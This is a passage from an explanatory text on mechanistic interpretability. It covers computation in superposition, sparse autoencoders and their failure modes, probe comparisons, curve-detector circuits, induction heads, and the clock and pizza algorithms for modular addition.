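In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) compared how many neurons a layer needs to store features with how many it needs to compute with them. They considered features that are either present or absent, and outputs that each compute the AND of two particular features, which is true when both are present. If only a few of $D$ features are active at once, a layer can store them with a width proportional to $\log D$. Computing $D$ outputs can take far more neurons, because the weights have to specify which two features each output depends on.

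There are $D!$ ways to order $D$ outputs, so specifying one of them takes about $D \log_2 D$ bits. A layer with $m$ inputs and $m$ outputs has $m^2$ weights. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are both fixed, a network that can be set to compute any of these orderings therefore needs a width of at least about

$$m \approx \sqrt{D \log_2 D}$$

For a million outputs, leaving out constant factors, this is about 4,500, compared with about 20 for storing them.

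Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit when at most two inputs are active. These networks remove small errors with two extra ReLU steps. A value $x$ that should be 0 or 1 becomes

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac14), \qquad x' = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - 2y)$$

This gives exactly 0 if $x$ is at most $\tfrac14$ and exactly 1 if $x$ is at least $\tfrac34$, so many such computations can follow one another without errors building up.

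### How a few neurons can compute many ANDs

The lower limit applies to a network design that must handle every possible ordering. Computing one fixed set of ANDs can take fewer neurons, as a 2024 construction by Hänni and colleagues illustrates. It computes the AND of every pair of inputs, provided that only a few inputs are active at once. Shi and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, and give it a bias of $-1$. With weights of 1, its activation is $\text{ReLU}(\text{number of connected active inputs} - 1)$, so it becomes active only if at least two of its inputs are.
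2. To read the AND of inputs A and B, average the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

A neuron connected to both A and B behaves like this:

| Active inputs connected to the neuron | Activation | Correct value of A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 1 |

The last two rows are errors. They matter little if few neurons connected to A and B are also connected to C, because the average then includes many correct activations and few wrong ones.

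Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to any given input with 5% probability. A pair of inputs then shares 25 neurons on average. If A and two inputs other than B are active, the reading for A AND B is typically about 0.1, when it should be 0. If A and B are both active, it is at least 1. The layer computes the AND of all 499,500 pairs, or about 50 for every neuron. The compound-word neurons in Pythia look similar, since each responds to many phrases and the summed activations of a few neurons identify a single phrase, but Gurnee and colleagues did not show that the model combines them in this way.

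If each input has its own dimension, the number of neurons needed for a fixed accuracy grows no faster than $(\log d)^8$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues point out that $(\log d)^8$ is about 25 billion for a million inputs, so the formula describes growth and is not a practical estimate. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons the construction needs is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d}$.

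Hänni and colleagues also proved that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of inputs from a suitable random layer. A successful probe for an AND is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to compute it.

### A hundred functions from fifty neurons?

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues seemed to have a simple example of training finding such weights. They trained a network with 50 neurons to compute $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 sparse inputs. A network of this size could compute half the functions perfectly and ignore the rest. An ignored output has an average squared error of $\tfrac16$ when its input is active, so the average over all 100 would be about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, apparently because it computed more functions than it had neurons.

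Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The original network placed its 100 inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. These directions overlapped slightly, so a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. The task for the 50 neurons was therefore equivalent to producing

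$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where the matrix $M$ contains the overlaps with their signs reversed. The neurons could lower the error by correcting some of this leakage, without computing any more of the ReLU functions.

Bhagat and colleagues tested this by removing $M$, and the network no longer did better than computing half the functions. When they replaced $M$ with random numbers, the advantage returned, and it grew with the size of those numbers up to a point. To check whether the leakage only helped training find a good solution, they also took a network trained with $M$ and continued training it without $M$. Its error immediately rose to that of the half-and-half solution. These controls are good evidence that the advantage depended on the leakage. The researchers only partly explained how the network used it, since a solution they built by hand from $M$ did not reach as low an error.

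Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the leakage. A network trained to minimize the usual squared error still computed half the functions and ignored the others, but one trained to minimize the fourth power of the error computed all 100 about equally well. By the fourth-power measure, the solution that computed only half the functions was about 28 times worse. Heimersheim also co-wrote both earlier papers.

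The fourth power penalizes large errors much more heavily than the square does. For example, an error of 1 on one output and 0 on another has a smaller sum of squares than an error of 0.8 on both (1 compared with 1.28), but a larger sum of fourth powers (1 compared with 0.82), so it is better to spread the error. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried, from 2.5 to 8, led to a similar solution.

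They then found that each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and that each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. The output weights approximately reverse the input weights, so each output depends mainly on the neurons that its input activates. The network also makes its outputs smaller than they should be, which reduces false readings on the many inactive outputs.

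To test this explanation, the researchers placed the activations from one input on another input's set of neurons. For every pair of inputs with sets of equal size, the strongest output was then the second input's. They also built networks from the explanation, using a list of which neurons belong to which input and just three numbers for the weights. The error, again measured by the fourth power, was only 13% higher than the trained network's. A version with newly designed sets did about as well, so the particular sets learned in training hardly matter.

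This is much stronger evidence of computation in superposition than a low error alone, because the explanation predicts the effects of changing the network and is nearly complete enough to rebuild it. But the network has only one hidden layer and a very simple task. Training with squared error did not make it share neurons for computation, although it was enough to make the earlier toy models share dimensions for storage. Language models train on yet another loss, so we can't tell from this experiment how often they compute this way.

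## Sparse autoencoders: recovering features that share dimensions

Researchers looking for a language model's features have only its activation vectors to work from. They must infer both the directions along which a layer stores its features and which features are active on each input. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to do both at once. It needs no labels, so it can find properties that nobody thought to look for. The idea comes from sparse coding, which Arora and colleagues used to separate the senses of a word.

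### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder has a large set of latents, usually many more than the layer has dimensions. Each latent has a direction $d_i$ of length one and, on each input, an activation $z_i$ that is zero or positive. An encoder computes these activations from the layer's activation vector $h$, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat h = b_d + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

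Here $W_e$ contains the encoder's weights, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned constants. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation of the latents:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\Big]$$

Without the penalty, the problem would have no single answer, because there are infinitely many ways to build a vector from more directions than dimensions. In the triangle of directions from the toy model of superposition, for example, the vector $(1, 0)$ equals $w_1$ but also $2w_1 + w_2 + w_3$, since the three directions add up to zero. The total activation is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours the description with a single active latent. The directions need a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the activations sparser, by shrinking the activations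 and lengthening the directions.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a transformer with one layer. The training went roughly as follows:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activation vectors. They collected 8 billion from an MLP layer with 512 neurons.
2. Start the autoencoder with random weights.
3. Encode and decode a batch of vectors, and compute the loss.
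4. Adjust the encoder and decoder slightly to lower the loss, keeping each direction at length one.
5. From time to time, find latents that have stopped activating, and reset their encoder weights to match vectors that the autoencoder reconstructs badly.
6. Repeat from step 3 with new vectors.

Other sparse-coding methods search more thoroughly for the best set of active directions. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder partly because it resembles an MLP layer. A more powerful method might recover features that the language model cannot access.

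### Shrinkage and how to avoid it

The penalty also makes the latents' activations too small. Suppose that only one latent is active, that its direction is exactly right, and that the feature's true strength is $a$. The loss is then

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

Its slope is zero when $-2(a - z) + \lambda = 0$, which gives

$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the autoencoder estimates a true value of 1 as 0.9. It subtracts the same 0.1 from weaker features, so 0.3 becomes 0.2, and anything below 0.1 becomes 0.

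TopK autoencoders keep the $k$ largest latent activations on each input and set the rest to zero. They minimize only the reconstruction error, without the penalty that would shrink the remaining activations. The drawback is that a simple input gets as many active latents as a complicated one. BatchTopK autoencoders let this number vary between inputs by keeping the largest activations across a whole batch instead.

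JumpReLU autoencoders give each latent a learned threshold $\theta_i$:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} t_i & \text{if } t_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $t_i$ is the value the encoder computes before this step. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged. The penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their activations, so it gives the autoencoder no reason to shrink them. Because a count doesn't change smoothly, training has to use an approximate gradient.

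### Naming a latent and testing the name

Latents come without labels, so researchers usually look at the text that activates a latent most, guess what the examples have in common, and test the guess. Bricken and colleagues did this in detail for a latent that seemed to detect Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. No neuron behaved similarly, and the one whose activations best matched the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

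Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The autoencoder had learned only from the layer's activations, not from their effect on the output, so this result is independent evidence that the model uses the latent's direction.

Nobody can examine thousands of latents this closely, so researchers automate part of the work. One language model reads examples and writes a description, and another uses only that description to predict where the latent will be active in new text. The BERT experiments with random directions showed how misleading the most strongly activating examples can be, so Bricken and colleagues sampled text from the whole range of activations. One of the researchers also scored 162 latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where a score above 8 meant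 fairly easy to interpret. This is a large gap, although the sample was small.

Most of these results come from an autoencoder with 4,096 latents. Replacing the layer's activations with this autoencoder's reconstructions preserved 79% of the reduction in loss that the layer normally provides. Using an autoencoder with 131,072 latents preserved 94.5%.

### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer transformer is a very weak language model, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the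 variance in the activations.

Many of the latents were more abstract than those in the small model. One responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, and to similar mistakes in C and Scheme, but not to a misspelling in ordinary English. It also responded to division by zero. The researchers held this latent at three times its highest normal activation while the model read correct code, and the model produced an error message for a bug that didn't exist. When they made the latent strongly negative on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

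Holding a latent at a chosen value is a form of steering. In the best-known example, Templeton and colleagues set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activation, and the model described itself as the bridge. These experiments are good evidence that the directions can change behaviour in ways that fit their labels, but weaker evidence about how the model normally uses them, because such extreme activations never occur in ordinary use.

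Templeton and colleagues also found latents for deception and power-seeking, but warned against inferring too much from them, since a model needs some representation of lying just to follow a detective story.

### Splitting, absorption and other failures

A larger autoencoder often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which is called splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest autoencoder became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. In the one-layer model, a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, split into three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes readable text. These distinctions may all be real, but researchers choose the number of latents, so we can't learn how many features the network has by counting latents.

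Absorption is a more serious problem when a latent is used as a detector. Suppose a layer stores "animal" and "dog" along perpendicular directions, and both have strength 1 whenever the text mentions a dog. Two latents, one for each feature, have a total activation of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The penalty on total activation therefore favours a "dog" latent that includes "animal", and the "animal" latent responds to cats and horses but not to dogs. Training a TopK autoencoder creates a similar pressure, since using one latent instead of two leaves room for another.

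The Arabic latent had gaps that look much like absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described later, in 2024. It failed to activate on several examples of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and a different latent for Arabic script was active in exactly those places.

Some latents never activate. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not activate on any of 10 million tokens. By this measure, about 2% of latents were dead in the smallest autoencoder, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents. Resetting dead latents during training, as in step 5 above, reduces their number.

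The latents also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on the same activations from Llama 3 8B and found that those with different starting weights shared only about 30% of their latents. Bricken and colleagues had seen more agreement on a smaller scale, between autoencoders for two separately trained one-layer transformers. The median correlation between a latent and its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Latents that recur across autoencoders are better candidates for features of the network than those that appear only once.

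Finally, the reconstruction always leaves something out. In Claude 3 Sonnet, it missed up to 35% of the variance, and the missing part can include concepts the model has learned. Claude could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest autoencoder. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. The team estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would get its own latent only in an autoencoder with roughly a billion working latents.

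### Autoencoders that stay close to random directions

Researchers can judge latents in a real language model only by indirect tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these tests can show if an autoencoder has found the right directions.

The first test used artificial data with known features. Each vector had 100 dimensions and combined an average of 20 active features out of 3,200, and some features were much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder's directions match the true features.

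For a real model, Gemma 2 2B, they compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose directions could barely leave their random starting points. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which means staying within about 37 degrees of it. The main scores were:

| Test | Fully trained | Kept near a random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
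| Predicting activity from an automatic description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a property with the single best latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Guessing scores 0.5 on the description and detection tests. The last test swaps latent activations between, for example, Paris and Tokyo, to try to change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while keeping its answer for the language as French.

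These autoencoders were not quite random, however. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any feature. Turning it 37 degrees towards the feature raises their cosine similarity from about 0 to 0.6, so a latent could still learn a good deal within the limit. The encoder could also learn when each latent should be active. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts to around 0.6.

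Training the directions helps, but the tests barely distinguish directions that can move freely during training from those whose movement is restricted. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match almost any property by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. Clearly beating these controls would be better evidence for a new design.

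### Comparisons with ordinary probes

Researchers can also judge sparse autoencoders by whether they help with a practical task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes that use latents with probes that use the activation vector directly. If latents match real concepts, a probe limited to a few of them should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns, especially when the training data are poor.

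They used 113 classification datasets and tried small training sets, unequal classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. For small training sets and unequal classes, they tested whether it helped to add latent-based probes to a set of ordinary methods to choose from. For wrong labels and changed test data, they compared a latent-based probe directly with logistic regression on the activation vector. On average, the latent-based probes brought no improvement under any condition, and they beat the ordinary ones on only 2.2% of the datasets.

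A latent for the phrase "living room" detected it almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the text into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

The results also depended heavily on which ordinary probes were used for comparison. When latent-based probes could use every token in the text and ordinary probes only the last one, the latent-based probes won on 19.6% of a smaller group of datasets. Once the ordinary probes also had a good way to combine tokens, that figure fell to 8.7%.

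At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported similar results in March 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chat model and tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. Probes that used a single autoencoder latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new data, and training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

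Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions, and these probes also did worse on the new data than probes on the original activations. The reconstructions had therefore lost information that mattered for the task. The team put less effort into sparse autoencoders afterwards, partly because of these results.

Marks, who had studied truth probes with Tegmark, objected that this kind of test provides little evidence about whether an autoencoder has decomposed the activations correctly, because even with a perfect set of latents, a probe that uses only a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary one. The general argument seems right, but it doesn't explain why probes did worse on the reconstructions, where they could use every dimension.

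### Finding properties nobody has named

In all these comparisons, the researchers already knew which property they wanted to detect. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are more useful when the property is unknown, for example when an auditor wants to know what biases a model's decisions, or a medical researcher what in a set of records predicts an illness. The base64 latents fit this argument well, because hardly anyone would have trained a probe to distinguish base64 that encodes readable text from base64 that doesn't.

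Both critical studies also found latents useful for spotting problems in data. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents responded mainly to full stops. The AI-written examples were more likely to end with one, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style. But the researchers found the same flaw with an ordinary probe when they looked at which tokens activated it most. Smith and colleagues likewise thought they could have found the flaws in their data without an autoencoder, given more time.

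It is therefore plausible that sparse autoencoders help with discovery, but this claim needs the same kind of comparison as the claim that they help with detection. Latents also don't have to be as reliable for discovery, because a latent that suggests a good hypothesis is useful even if it is incomplete or would disappear with a different random start, as long as researchers then test the hypothesis another way.

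### Splitting the weights instead

Activations depend on the text as well as on the network, so a latent may reflect a pattern in the data that the network does little with. Transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes, are one response to this. Parameter decomposition goes further and, as Shi and colleagues describe it, splits the trained weights themselves into components. It writes a weight matrix as a sum,

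$$W = \sum_c P_c$$

and looks for simple components of which only a few matter on any one input.

The toy model of superposition shows what a good answer would look like. Its first step computes $h = Wf$, and we can write the matrix as

$$W = \sum_i w_i\, e_i^\top$$

where $e_i$ is a vector with a one in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Each component reads the strength of one feature and adds that much of the feature's direction to $h$. If a feature is absent, removing its component changes nothing, so a sparse input needs only a few components. A matrix that stores 20 features in 5 dimensions would split into 20 components, which means that components, like latents, can outnumber dimensions.

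Braun and colleagues originally built the network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons to test a method of this kind. Their method searches for components that add up to the original weights, so, unlike an autoencoder, it should leave almost nothing out. The difficulty is working out which components the network needs for each input. A component can also be hard to name, and researchers still have to remove it and measure the effect to find out what it does.

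## Circuits read directly from the weights

Parameter decomposition searches the weights for simple components automatically. In an older approach, researchers examine the weights themselves, starting from units they already understand.

A circuit is a part of a network's computation, given as components and the connections between them, that carries out a particular task. In the circuits that Olah and colleagues describe, the components are features and the connections are weights. If one feature lies along direction $u$ in one layer, another lies along direction $v$ in the next, and the matrix $W$ connects the two layers, the strength of the connection is

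$$v^\top W u$$

The connection between two single neurons is just the weight between them. A weight of 0.8 means little by itself, but if the first neuron detects wheels and the second detects cars, it means that a wheel counts as evidence for a car. Reading an algorithm off the weights means interpreting enough connections this way to explain how the network computes something. Such an explanation is testable because it should predict the effect of editing the weights.

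### Curve detectors

Researchers can interpret a weight only if they are right about what the units at both ends detect. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 detect curves, and four of these concern the images that activate them. Images optimized to activate these units consistently show curves. Photographs that strongly activate a unit contain curves at the expected orientation, while those that activate it moderately tend to contain flatter or misaligned curves. Each unit responded to artificially drawn curves only near its own orientation, and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. The fourth is the rotation test from the first section.

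These tests have different weaknesses. Optimized images can be unrepresentative, and photographs can mislead because the things they show often occur together. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of the curve detectors show clocks. A drawing avoids this problem because it can show the curve without the clock.

The other three arguments are based on the weights. They concern how earlier units produce the curve detectors, how later units use them, and whether someone can rebuild them by hand.

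The curve detectors get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. When a simple curve detector and a full one have the same orientation, the 5-by-5 grid of weights between them has positive values in the shape of the curve, surrounded by zeros and small negative values. The full detector therefore responds when each point along the arc has a short piece of curve running in the right direction. If the simple detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. The pattern is the same for each full detector except for rotation, so an explanation of one largely explains the others. In the next layer, units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes use the curve detectors as one would expect.

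This account omits many smaller weights whose role the researchers do not understand, and its grids combine two successive sets of weights but leave out the ReLU between them.

A more demanding test is to build the circuit from scratch. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial curve-detecting circuit by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm. According to Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the artificial circuit had hundreds of neurons over five layers, and a small Python program generated its weights. The artificial neurons responded much like the learned ones to drawn curves of various radii and orientations, but they handled colour and texture less well. The algorithm the researchers read from the weights is therefore enough to detect curves. The test can't rule out that the learned neurons also respond to something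 rare that the drawings did not include.

### Cars and dog heads

The same approach works for some more complex features. The car detector in layer 4c gets its input from detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels in the previous layer. Windows excite it at the top of its grid and wheels excite it at the bottom, so it responds to a particular arrangement of parts, not just their presence.

InceptionV1 also has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. The pathways inhibit each other over three layers, and then both excite units that respond to a head facing either way. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Olah reports that, in a test on a circuit of this kind, removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

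### How an attention head works

Attention heads have no counterpart in InceptionV1, so researchers needed a new way to read their weights. Let $h_i$ be the residual stream at token $i$. A head multiplies it by three matrices to produce a query $W_Q h_i$, a key $W_K h_i$ and a value $W_V h_i$. It compares the query of the current token $i$ with the key of each token $j$ up to and including $i$:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j) = h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, h_j$$

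(leaving out a scaling factor). It then converts these scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to 1, and adds the following to the current token's stream:

$$\sum_{j \leq i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, h_j$$

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head's four matrices matter only in pairs. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, which they call the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, determines what it copies from there. Researchers can combine these products with the embedding matrix and the final matrix to get tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, then look up how one token affects another.

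In transformers with a single layer of attention heads and no MLPs, these tables show a characteristic mistake. Suppose one head helps to complete both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise the scores of "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit raises both scores regardless of which word attended to "keep", so the head must also make "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" more likely. The researchers found many such errors by reading the weights.

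### Induction heads

With two layers, heads can work together. Suppose that a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, and that each word is one token. The model can then predict "Dursley" as follows:

1. At "Dursley", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and copies information about "Mrs" into the stream at "Dursley".
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in the second layer forms a query from "Mrs". Its key at "Dursley" comes from the copied information, so the two match and the head attends to "Dursley".
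3. The OV circuit of this second head raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

The two heads complete "A B ... A" with B, so after "Mrs Dursley ... Mrs" they predict "Dursley". The second head is called an induction head. One ordinary layer isn't enough, because the attention score depends only on the residual streams at the two tokens, and without the first head the stream at "Dursley" contains nothing about the token before it.

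The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested this with sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places.

They also checked the weights. If a table $M$ describes how tokens affect the scores of tokens, and

$$Mv = \lambda v$$

with $\lambda$ positive, then the group of tokens in $v$ raises its own scores, which is what copying should do. A random matrix has about as many negative values of $\lambda$ as positive ones. For the induction heads, the values were overwhelmingly positive, both in the OV circuit and in the part of the QK circuit that should match A with the copied A. This is strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix can have only positive values of $\lambda$ and still lower some tokens' own scores.

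### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Language models usually predict tokens late in a text better than early ones, because they have more context to use. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured this in-context learning as the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th. The paper studied 34 transformers and proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning.

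The first evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning is that it improved sharply as they formed. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the difference in loss between the earlier and later positions jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position as at the earlier one. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. In one-layer models, induction heads never formed and in-context learning stayed weak. The changes in individual predictions also fit. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the model became much better at predicting repeated names but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". This evidence is all correlational, so something else that forms at the same time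 could be responsible.

The researchers then changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token:

$$k_j' = \beta\, k_j + (1-\beta)\, k_{j-1}$$

where training sets $\beta$, between 0 and 1, for each head. This does the first head's job, so one layer should now be enough. In-context learning did develop in one-layer models with this change, and it developed earlier than usual in two-layer models.

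The strongest evidence comes from ablation. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, and in small models without MLPs almost all of it seemed to come from these heads. The researchers did not run these ablations on their largest models, where the evidence is the same jump during training and some striking examples. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model meets their definition of an induction head on random tokens, but also attends to the matching word when the same sentence appears in English, French and German.

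Olsson and colleagues grade their best evidence as follows:

| Models | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | They account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The claim in the bottom right entry matters most for commercial models, and "medium" seems too high a rating for it. Large models can contain many other combinations of heads, which might form in the same window. The evidence about how the heads work is also weaker for large models. The researchers identified induction heads in every model by their behaviour on repeated random text, but they could work out the mechanism from the weights only in small models without MLPs.

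### Adding on a clock

The transformer whose weights researchers have read most completely does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 5 + 9 is 2. One way to compute this is to turn each number into an angle, at 30 degrees per hour, so 5 becomes 150 degrees and 9 becomes 270. Their sum, 420 degrees, is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

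Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a one-layer transformer had learned to do this with a clock of 113 hours. They had trained it on 30% of all pairs of numbers. It works as follows:

1. The embedding turns each number $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for a whole number $k$, called the frequency.
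2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two inputs into the cosine and sine of the total angle:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. The final weights give each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct answer.

4. The network does this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

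The network needs several frequencies because at any single frequency, some wrong answer scores almost as high as the right one. For example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 out of 1 at frequency 14, but −0.99 at frequency 35.

Several checks support this account. The weights from the 512 MLP neurons to the scores consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Projecting the neurons' activations onto these directions gives the predicted functions of $a+b$, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. When the researchers replaced the activations of 433 neurons with simple formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, the loss rose by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores badly hurt performance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise.

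With these checks, the result reaches the fifth grade on the scale in the first section, an explained computation. Few other results do, and the task's exact mathematical description helped.

### How the circuit forms during training

The network also shows grokking, which means it starts to generalise long after memorising its training examples. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on new pairs until around 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

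Knowing the circuit let Nanda and colleagues follow what happened in between. They measured the loss on the training pairs after removing the five frequencies from the scores, which shows how well the network does without the clock. They also measured the loss with only those frequencies. Training had three phases:

- **Memorization** (up to pass 1,400). The network learned the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
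- **Circuit formation** (1,400 to 9,400). Its ordinary losses barely changed, but it did worse and worse on training pairs without the five frequencies. It was gradually replacing memorised answers with the clock.
- **Cleanup** (9,400 to 14,000). The memorised answers disappeared, and performance on new pairs suddenly improved.

The likely cause is weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, because the clock works with smaller weights than memorisation does. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar pressure did not grok. The sudden improvement came after thousands of passes of gradual change that accuracy alone did not reveal. But these measurements required knowing the final circuit, and they do not predict when the improvement will come.

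### A pizza instead of a clock

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can learn different algorithms for the same task, in this case adding two numbers on a 59-hour clock. An ordinary one-layer transformer used the clock algorithm, which places the numbers on circles and adds their angles. A one-layer transformer with constant attention, whose heads attended equally to both numbers, also placed them on circles but took the midpoint between their positions.

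On a 12-hour clock, 5 and 9 lie at 150 and 270 degrees, and their midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 210 degrees. The midpoint of 1 and 1 lies in the opposite direction, at 30 degrees. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and the midpoints of all such pairs lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only needs to compute which line is closest to the midpoint. The algorithm is called Pizza because the regions around the lines look like pizza slices.

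The clock algorithm has to multiply functions of the two inputs, which attention makes possible because it multiplies attention weights by values. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. They can double the midpoint's angle $t$, for instance, using the approximation

$$\cos 2t \approx |\cos t| - |\sin t|$$

The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 4 and 10 and of 1 and 7 are both at the centre, although the answers are 2 and 8. Its score for an answer $c$ therefore has an extra factor, which is small when the inputs are far apart:

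$$\big|\cos(w(a-b)/2)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one of its circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, while the ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The constant-attention network was right 33% of the time with one circle and 91% with three, because each circle works for differences where the others fail.

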